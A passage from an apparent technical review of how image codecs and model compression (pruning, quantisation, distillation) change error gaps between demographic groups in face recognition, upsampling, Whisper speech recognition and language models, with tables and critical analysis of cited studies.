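Hand-designed codecs can also have unequal effects. JPEG separates brightness from colour, usually stores colour at a lower resolution, and rounds away fine detail. In *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022) measured how JPEG compression affects software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Half the pairs in their test showed the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

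JPEG quality runs from 0 to 100. At 95, compression made no noticeable difference. The table shows accuracy at a quality of 5, which is extreme compression, for models trained on a racially balanced set of faces.

| | Skin type 2 | Skin type 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed test images | 96.3% | 94.9% | 1.5 points |
| Compressed test images | 68.5% | 60.3% | 8.1 points |
| Compressed test and training images | 85.9% | 77.0% | 9.0 points |

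Training on compressed images helped both groups considerably but slightly widened the gap. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) similarly found that training on low-resolution faces did not consistently narrow the differences in false match rates between groups. African faces had the highest false match rate throughout.

Storing colour at full resolution reduced false matches for every group that Yucer and colleagues studied, and reduced the spread of false-match rates between groups by about 16% in one test and 11% in another. But it also makes the file larger at the same quality setting. A comparison at equal file size would show whether colour is the best use of the extra bits.

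### Upsampling and its competing definitions of fairness

Research on this problem began with upsampling, which produces a detailed image from a very small one. An upsampling program called PULSE became notorious when it turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into a white man. The program has to fill in missing detail, as a decoder does when the code is too short. Jalal and colleagues proposed several ways to judge whether the resulting errors are fair:

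- Representation demographic parity requires members of every group to be equally likely to come back as members of their own group.
- Proportional representation requires each group to make up the same share of the output images as of the originals.
- Conditional proportional representation requires those shares to match among all the people whose photographs produce the same small image.

Keeping each group's share the same conflicts with parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. Suppose 80% of people belong to group A and 20% to group B. To keep the shares the same, the program must turn as many A faces into B faces as B faces into A faces, which makes B's error rate four times A's. Only a program that makes no such errors can meet both requirements. Jalal and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever one group is a majority and the small images do not always show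 whether a face belongs to it.

Parity also depends on the choice of groups. Turning a South Asian face into an East Asian one is an error if the two are separate groups, but not if both count as Asian. The program therefore cannot satisfy parity under both groupings if it ever turns a face from one group into the other.

Posterior sampling picks a possible original at random, weighted by how probable each is given the small image, instead of returning the most likely one. It satisfies conditional proportional representation for any choice of groups and needs no group labels. In a test with 125 cats and 500 dogs reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 cats into dogs and 10 dogs into cats. Posterior sampling turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats. These counts are similar, but the error rates are 56% for cats and 12% for dogs. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller group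 will always have the higher error rate under conditional proportional representation.

All three definitions check only whether a face stays in its group. A program that returned the same woman's face for every woman would pass a test of parity between women and everyone else. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, instead measure the distance between the distribution of a group's reconstructed images and that of its real images, and call the program fair if this distance is the same for every group.

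This definition conflicts with realism when one group is a majority. If the output images as a whole have the same distribution as real images, the groups' distortions must cancel out. With two groups making up 80% and 20% of the images, the smaller group's distance is then four times the larger group's, unless both are zero.

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) tested five methods against the fairness definitions from Jalal and colleagues. They trained each method once on FairFace and once on a subset in which more than 80% of the faces were white. The share of faces that changed racial category was higher after training on the unbalanced subset, rising from 36% to 68% with a diffusion method called DDRM but only from 31% to 33% with posterior sampling, which used a closely related kind of model. The type of network therefore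 does not by itself determine how strongly a method favours common faces. The unbalanced subset also had only about 20,000 images, compared with 87,000 in the full set, which could account for some of DDRM's increase. No method met the definitions statistically, even after balanced training.

### Faces in less than a kilobyte

Identity documents can store a face photograph in a printed barcode, which has room for only a few hundred bytes. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compared codecs for this purpose, including one developed by their employer, the biometrics company Innovatrics. Most of their demographic tests used images of 112 by 112 pixels, for which limits of 1,024 and 512 bytes allow 0.65 and 0.33 bits per pixel. Even the lower of these bitrates is about 16 times the one in the human test above.

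The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest equal-error rates among Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people, measured with the ArcFace recognition model. The equal-error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. JPEG-AI and the Innovatrics codec are learned codecs.

| Codec | Gap at 1,024 bytes | Gap at 512 bytes |
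|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| JPEG-AI | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| WebP | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| AVIF | 0.35 | 3.12 |
| Innovatrics codec | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| HEIF | 0.51 | 8.35 |
| JPEG | 0.58 | 12.30 |
| JPEG 2000 | 3.62 | 9.93 |

At 1,024 bytes, every codec except JPEG 2000 added less than half a percentage point to the gap. At 512 bytes, the older codecs had much larger gaps, but they also failed overall, with JPEG's equal-error rate at 33.4%.

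Compression can make recognition less equal when measured by the difference between groups' error rates, but more equal when measured by their ratio. With another recognition model, EdgeFace, JPEG 2000 compression at 1,024 bytes raised the equal-error rate from 0.28% to 5.19% for white people and from 0.98% to 9.85% for Black people. The difference grew from 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 3.5 to 1.9.

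The extra harm from JPEG 2000 consisted of false rejections. Hurtik and Sochor also set the threshold so that 1% of all comparisons between different people produced a false match. At that threshold, the gap in false matches between ethnic groups was about the same with JPEG 2000 as with uncompressed images. The added risk for a traveller is that a border gate fails to match them with their own document.

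A second data set had estimated skin tones but only about 105 people, with just four to seven people for some tones. With ArcFace, JPEG 2000 multiplied the gap in recognition between skin tones by roughly 13 (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 47). People with the darkest tone were among the easiest to recognise and people with a slightly lighter tone were the hardest, so the results do not support the claim that recognition is simply worse for darker skin.

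The Innovatrics codec brightened darker faces slightly more than lighter ones. At 1,024 bytes, average brightness rose by 1.28% for the darkest third of the skin-tone scale and by 0.23% for the lightest third. Qiu and colleagues found a change in the same direction at far lower bitrates, but the Innovatrics codec's brightening did not noticeably affect recognition.

### Prospects for a fairer codec

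No one appears to have published a codec designed to reduce these disparities. *Fair Representations by Compression* (2021) lowers the bitrate to hide group membership instead. The Innovatrics codec comes closer in effect, since it had the smallest gap in the table at 512 bytes. It is trained to keep the features that a recognition model uses to identify someone, with no requirement about demographic groups. A reconstructed face could keep those features and still have the wrong skin tone.

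Qiu and colleagues suggest combining balanced training data with a codec that preserves the overall distribution of images. According to the result from Ohayon and colleagues, such a codec would distort both groups equally only if they were equally common among the images it compressed, or if it distorted neither. Qiu and colleagues also suggest a separate codec for each combination of facial features. Few collections have the labels this would need, and each codec would have fewer faces to learn from.

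The file would also have to record which codec to use. Recording one of six skin types would take at most 3 of the 82 bits available at 0.02 bpp. Recording one of the 960 combinations of the six features in RFW would take up to 10 bits, or about an eighth of the file. Storing the average skin tone directly might be a simpler way to prevent the most visible change, but it would not prevent changes to eye shape or hair.

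## Pruning, quantising and distilling models

A large neural network has millions or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a phone or a cheap server may not be able to store or run a model that size. Developers therefore compress the model and usually check its average accuracy afterwards. That average can stay almost the same while predictions for a small group get worse.

### Four ways to shrink a model

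Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network, such as layers. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. This can harm a small group, because a weight that matters for only a few people's data tends to stay small. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data and has a loss of $w^2$, where $w$ is a single weight, while group B has a loss of $(1-w)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $w=0.1$. If pruning then sets $w$ to 0, A's loss falls from 0.01 to 0 and B's rises from 0.81 to 1, but the average rises only from 0.09 to 0.10.

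Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit weight 16 and a 3-bit weight 8. If a block of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.6, 3 bits allow steps of 0.2, so a weight of 0.04 becomes zero, as it would under pruning. With 8 bits the steps would be about 0.005 and the weight would hardly change. Any small weights that serve a rare group are therefore most at risk when the number of bits is very low.

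Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the original model (the teacher). The student has less capacity, and its training gives little weight to mismatches with the teacher's outputs for people who are rare in the training examples. The student can also copy the teacher's mistakes about these people.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a table of weights with the product of two thinner tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, while two tables of 1,000 by 100 have a total of 200,000. The factorisation that minimises the average squared change in the layer's outputs is PCA on those outputs, without subtracting their averages. It can drop a direction that matters mainly to a small group, for the same reason that ordinary PCA can. The results by group below come from the other three methods.

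### Slopes, curvature and the loss from pruning

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain pruning's unequal effect by looking at how each group's loss responds to a change in the weights. They measure the rise in a group's loss after pruning, so they compare the group with itself under the original model. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights, they show that

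$$\text{rise in loss}_a\;\le\;\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert+\tfrac12\,\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The gradient $g_a$ is the slope of the group's loss at the trained weights, and $\lambda(H_a)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures how sharply that loss can curve upwards.

Training stops where the average loss is flat, but each group's own loss may still have a slope there. In the example with one weight, the slopes at $w=0.1$ are 0.2 for A and −1.8 for B. They have opposite signs and cancel when weighted by group size, so the slope for B, the smaller group, has to be nine times as steep. Pruning the weight lowers $w$ by 0.1, to zero. The slopes change A's loss by −0.02 and B's by +0.18, and curvature adds 0.01 to each. Pruning can therefore improve results for a majority while harming a minority.

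Tran and colleagues prove that when there are two groups, the smaller one has the steeper slope. This need not hold with three groups. For example, if groups with shares of 40%, 40% and 20% have slopes of 1, −1 and 0, the weighted average slope is zero, but the smallest group has the least steep slope.

Curvature depends partly on how certain the model is. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives a probability $f$, the upper bound on a group's curvature includes the term $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 when $f$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $f$ is 0.99. Predictions near the boundary between yes and no are also the ones that a small change can flip. Even a large group can therefore be vulnerable if its cases are hard.

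The formula gives an upper bound on the harm but does not predict whether a group will be harmed or helped. If compression had moved $w$ up instead of down, B would have gained. The approximation is also less reliable for large changes, such as removing 90% of a network's weights.

In their main experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a network to classify faces by ethnicity. White faces made up 42% of the images and a category called "Others" made up 7%. With more pruning, accuracy held steady or rose for white faces and fell sharply for "Others". But ethnicity was both the demographic group and the label the network had to predict. If pruning makes a network guess the most common label more often, it would label more faces white, which raises accuracy for white faces and lowers it for everyone else. Pruning might distribute errors differently in a task where the network predicts something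 other than the demographic group.

### Early evidence from faces

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. Yet the false-positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the model called blond, rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. These are relative increases, and the actual error rates give a different impression:

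| | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| False negatives | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

The 49.5% increase amounts to less than half a percentage point. False negatives rose more for women than for men, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both.

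Hooker and colleagues link the damage to rarity, because blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Rarity could explain why the original model missed most blond men, but it explains less well the rise in false positives, which affects men without blond hair. Judging by the published error rates, men make up about 44% of the people without blond hair in the test, so men without blond hair are not a rare group.

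Pruning also does less harm when developers do it well. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, removed 90% to 95% of the weights from networks trained on the same photographs and found no significant rise in any of their bias measures. When they removed more than 95%, bias increased for some attributes. They credit their better accuracy to longer training and to choosing the smallest weights across the whole network instead of within each layer.

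One of their measures is bias amplification. If women make up 60% of the people with wavy hair but 65% of those the model labels as having it, the amplification is 0.05. Before any pruning, a network trained only to recognise oval faces had an amplification of 0.15 with respect to sex, compared with 0.04 for a network trained on 40 attributes together. The way a developer trains a model can therefore greatly affect its bias, even without pruning.

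### Compressing Whisper

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compressed several sizes of the speech recognition model Whisper in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*. They pruned half the weights with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal passing through it. Their main test set, Fair-Speech, has 26,471 recordings of 593 people reading prompts for a voice assistant.

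In the largest Whisper model, pruning raised the share of words transcribed wrongly by 7.89 percentage points for Black speakers and 0.43 points for Asian speakers, the best-served group. These figures imply that the gap between them grew from about 6.7 to 14.2 points, a rise of 111%. Ginjala and colleagues express the gap as extra correction time, which grows from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech if each error takes five seconds to correct. The percentage rise doesn't depend on the time assumed per error.

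A slower search for the best transcript reduced the increase to 86%. Differences in background noise did not explain the gap between ethnic groups, although the researchers could not rule out other differences in recording quality.

Quantisation to 4 bits changed the large model little. On Common Voice, a public collection of read speech, one 4-bit method significantly raised the error rate for only one accent, British English, by 0.73 points. The same method raised the smallest Whisper model's error rate much more, by between 5.5 points for Canadian speakers and 13.2 points for African speakers. The small model also produced more runaway transcripts, which repeat phrases or grow far too long. For speakers of Kanuri, a West African language, the share of recordings with runaway transcripts rose from 4.5% to 30.3%, though there were only 66 recordings.

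Distillation usually made the groups' error rates more similar. Ginjala and colleagues compared teachers and students in 27 settings, using the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's. The ratio fell in 21 settings, mostly in comparisons between accents, and barely changed in two. It rose in the other four, which all compared ethnic groups on Fair-Speech for one medium-sized teacher and its student.

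However, every group had more errors after distillation. The ratio between groups' error rates can fall while the difference between them grows, as happened with faces compressed with JPEG 2000.

### Pruning a speech language model

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, studied a system that feeds Whisper's encoder into a language model through a small connecting network. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the connecting network after each removal. The table gives error rates on Fair-Speech for the version that starts with 32 encoder layers.

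| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

Removing two layers slightly improved the average but made results worse for Black speakers. The researchers trained each version only once, and another run might shift results by a similar amount, so this contrast is uncertain. Chance in training is much less likely to explain the growth of the gap from 13.5 to 24.5 points.

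Kolluri and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, which trains small added tables of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. This lowered the error rate for every group, but with ten layers removed, the rate fell by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and only 3.3 for Black speakers. LoRA also raised the ratio from 1.99 to 2.20 in the system with no layers removed, so its uneven effect is not limited to pruned models. The training recordings came from Common Voice and may resemble some groups' speech more than others'.

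Kolluri and colleagues also tested accents on Common Voice and concluded from the ratios that the gaps there persisted without clearly widening. Removing eight layers lowered the ratio between American speakers and those with Indian or other South Asian accents from 1.42 to 1.39, but increased the difference from 4.7 to 7.0 points. On Fair-Speech, too, the difference grew and the ratio ended slightly lower, so the results on the two data sets differ less than the conclusion suggests.

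Both speech studies test significance as if every recording were independent. But Fair-Speech has about 45 recordings per person, so a few speakers whom the compressed model handles badly could strongly affect the results, and the tests overstate how certain those results are.

### Opposite shifts in language models

A language model can become less accurate for one group or give more stereotyped answers about that group. These are separate changes, and much of the apparent disagreement about quantisation comes from confusing them.

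In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) measured stereotyping with WinoBias, a test in which a model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. They counted how often Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, scored the stereotypical answer above the alternative. Quantising the model to 3 bits with the OmniQuant method left this share almost unchanged overall, but raised it by about 6 percentage points for the male group and lowered it by about 4 for the female group.

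Some of this could be noise. For another compression method, Wu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −9.1 to +4.2 points for the overall change on WinoBias. If the intervals for the male and female groups are as wide, neither shift on its own is distinguishable from no change. The largest of their many subgroup changes is a fall of 53.1 points for sentences about secretaries, with an interval of −77.7 to −14.1.

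In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found much smaller differences between groups. In 70 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, quantisation changed the probability of "yes" by a similar amount for every demographic group. On WinoBias, the difference in accuracy between male and female sentences generally changed by less than 3 points.

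The two studies disagree on WinoBias, but they measured different things, and both results could be true of a single model. Marcuzzi and colleagues also used a different quantisation method, AWQ, which could matter. The choice of model or benchmark cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies tested the same Llama model on WinoBias. Bit width cannot fully explain it either, since Marcuzzi and colleagues also included a 3-bit version.

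In half of the WinoBias sentences the correct answer fits the stereotype, and in the other half it goes against it. Suppose that quantisation has the following effects:

| | Correct when the answer fits the stereotype | Correct when it does not | Accuracy | Stereotypical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, original | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Male, quantised | 86% | 54% | 70% | 66% |
| Female, original | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
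| Female, quantised | 76% | 64% | 70% | 56% |

Accuracy stays at 70% for both groups, but stereotypical answers rise by 6 points for one group and fall by 4 for the other. This assumes the stereotype score covers both halves of the test. Computing accuracy and the stereotype score for the same compressed model would show whether this happened.

Similar changes in probability can lead to different decisions. If a model gives two applicants "yes" probabilities of 0.52 and 0.51, and quantisation lowers both by 0.015, only the first stays above 0.5. Marcuzzi and colleagues found less fair results when models had to write out an answer. When models could choose between groups or decline to choose, stronger quantisation made them decline less often and favour some groups more.

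The evidence from income predictions is less convincing. The Llama model's demographic-parity gap was 6.1 points before compression, 0.6 in one 8-bit version and 13.8 in another, although 8-bit quantisation hardly changed the model's general accuracy. The test has only 200 prompts, so a few different answers can change the gap substantially.

### Losing the answer "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked at individual questions instead of averages. They used 12,148 questions from the bias test BBQ that don't include enough information for an answer, so the right response is always "unknown". They asked each question five times and selected those to which the original model never gave the stereotypical answer. The table shows how many of these received at least one stereotypical answer after quantisation.

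| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

The questions were chosen because they had no stereotypical answers, so the number of such answers could not fall, and some of the increase could be random variation. Random variation probably explains little of the increase, because the figures at 8 bits are very low.

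Rath and Maliakkal argue that compressed models fall back on stereotypes when they lose the ability to say "unknown". Their averages only partly support this. From the original to the 3-bit versions, "unknown" fell from 76.4% to 63.1% of answers, and stereotypical answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers name the other person, so these must have risen from about 6% to 13%. The extra guesses split almost evenly between the stereotypical answer and its opposite.

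They also write that standard quality checks miss these changes. One such check, perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. At 3 bits it rose by 10% to 83%, which a developer would notice. The claim is more accurate at 4 bits, where perplexity rose by only 2.8% for Mistral-7B, the model with the most newly stereotyped answers.

### Does compression forget rare things first?

Wu and colleagues also tested the common assumption that compressed models lose rare knowledge first, using PopQA, a set of factual questions sorted by the popularity of their subjects. The original model was far more accurate on popular subjects, and this remained true after mild compression. But compressed models kept a larger share of the rare facts they had known than of the others. Of the questions Llama had answered correctly before compression, it missed 19% of those on rare subjects and 38% to 40% of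 the rest after 5% of its layers were removed.

Some correct answers about obscure subjects may be easy guesses, such as a common occupation, and compression would affect these less than memorised facts. The pattern was also less consistent on a second set of questions. Obscure facts are also not the same as information about demographic minorities.

Languages offer a comparison closer to groups of people. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, report that compression harms multilingual ability more than factual knowledge. Their multilingual score, however, is half a test of social bias. Comparing only the exam questions for Llama-3.1-8B gives a more mixed result:

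| Compression | Accuracy retained, English exam | Accuracy retained, multilingual exam |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 66% | 73% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit quantisation | 100% | 88% |
| Minitron-Depth, distillation after removing layers | 99% | 76% |

Quantisation and distillation reduced performance more in other languages than in English, but pruning did not. The researchers also found no consistent extra loss for languages with little training data.

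### Making compression account for groups

A pruning rule can account for groups by scoring each weight on how much its removal would harm the worst-affected group. In the one-weight example, removing the weight adds only 0.01 to the average loss but 0.19 to group B's, so such a rule would be more likely to keep it.

Tran and colleagues instead change training to require each group's loss to equal the overall loss. They tested this on a small network that classified faces by ethnicity, with age bands as the groups. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across age bands.

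| Weights removed | Ordinary pruning: accuracy | Gap (points) | With equal losses after pruning: accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 17.9 | 53.8% | 17.2 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 18.6 | 53.2% | 16.1 |
| 70% | 52.9% | 15.2 | 49.7% | 16.3 |
| 90% | 55.9% | 13.4 | 47.2% | 5.0 |

The large improvement at 90% came with a loss of almost 9 points of accuracy. The best-served age band must have lost at least 3.7 points, since its accuracy was at least 55.9% before and at most 52.2% afterwards. The averages do not show whether the worst-served band gained anything, so the smaller gap may reflect levelling down. Ordinary pruning also had its smallest gap at 90%, so this network did not show the harm the method is meant to correct. In tests on larger networks, Tran and colleagues report smaller gaps with similar overall accuracy.

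### Calibration data

Wanda and many quantisation methods run a small sample of data, the calibration set, through the model to see which weights matter. Suppose a weight of 0.5 carries a signal of strength 1 for a tenth of speakers and none for the rest. Wanda uses the root-mean-square signal, so the weight's score is $0.5\times\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.16. If the calibration set includes none of those speakers, the score is zero and Wanda removes the weight. If those speakers make up half the set, the score is 0.35.

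Including smaller groups in the calibration data is therefore an easy remedy to try. Ginjala and colleagues calibrated Wanda on 128 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. They did not test a more varied set, which would show how much of the 111% increase came from the choice of recordings.

In the closest measured result, von Rad and colleagues replaced general web text in the calibration set with reasoning problems, and a pruned Llama model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 36.9% to 55%. The new set included problems from the same collection as the test, so the calibration data may need to match the task closely. The change did not significantly help quantised models. Von Rad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adjusting the calibration data improved performance across languages.

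### Checks before release

A developer cannot infer these effects from average performance. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.36, not statistically significant) between how much performance a model retained and how well it kept its fairness scores.

Kolluri and colleagues recommend making the worst group's error rate an explicit condition for release. They treated a system as usable if its average error rate was at most 40%. The version with eight layers removed passes at 37.6%, even though it gets 51% of Black speakers' words wrong. Applying the same 40% limit to every group would allow removing four layers but not six.

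Developers have to measure error gaps between demographic groups on the compressed model itself, because tests of the original do not show how large the gaps will be after compression. Those tests can still help a developer choose between models, since Ginjala and colleagues found that compression hardly changed which Whisper models had the most unequal error rates.

Where group labels are missing, Hooker and colleagues suggest training 30 compressed and 30 uncompressed models and inspecting the examples on which the two sets' most common answers differ. On CelebA, rare attributes were overrepresented among these images. The compressed models got only about half of them right, which Hooker and colleagues take as a sign that the images are hard. However, with two possible answers, one set must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so accuracy near 50% is partly built into the method. Someone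 still has to label these images by group, but there are far fewer to label (3,229 with 90% of the weights removed).
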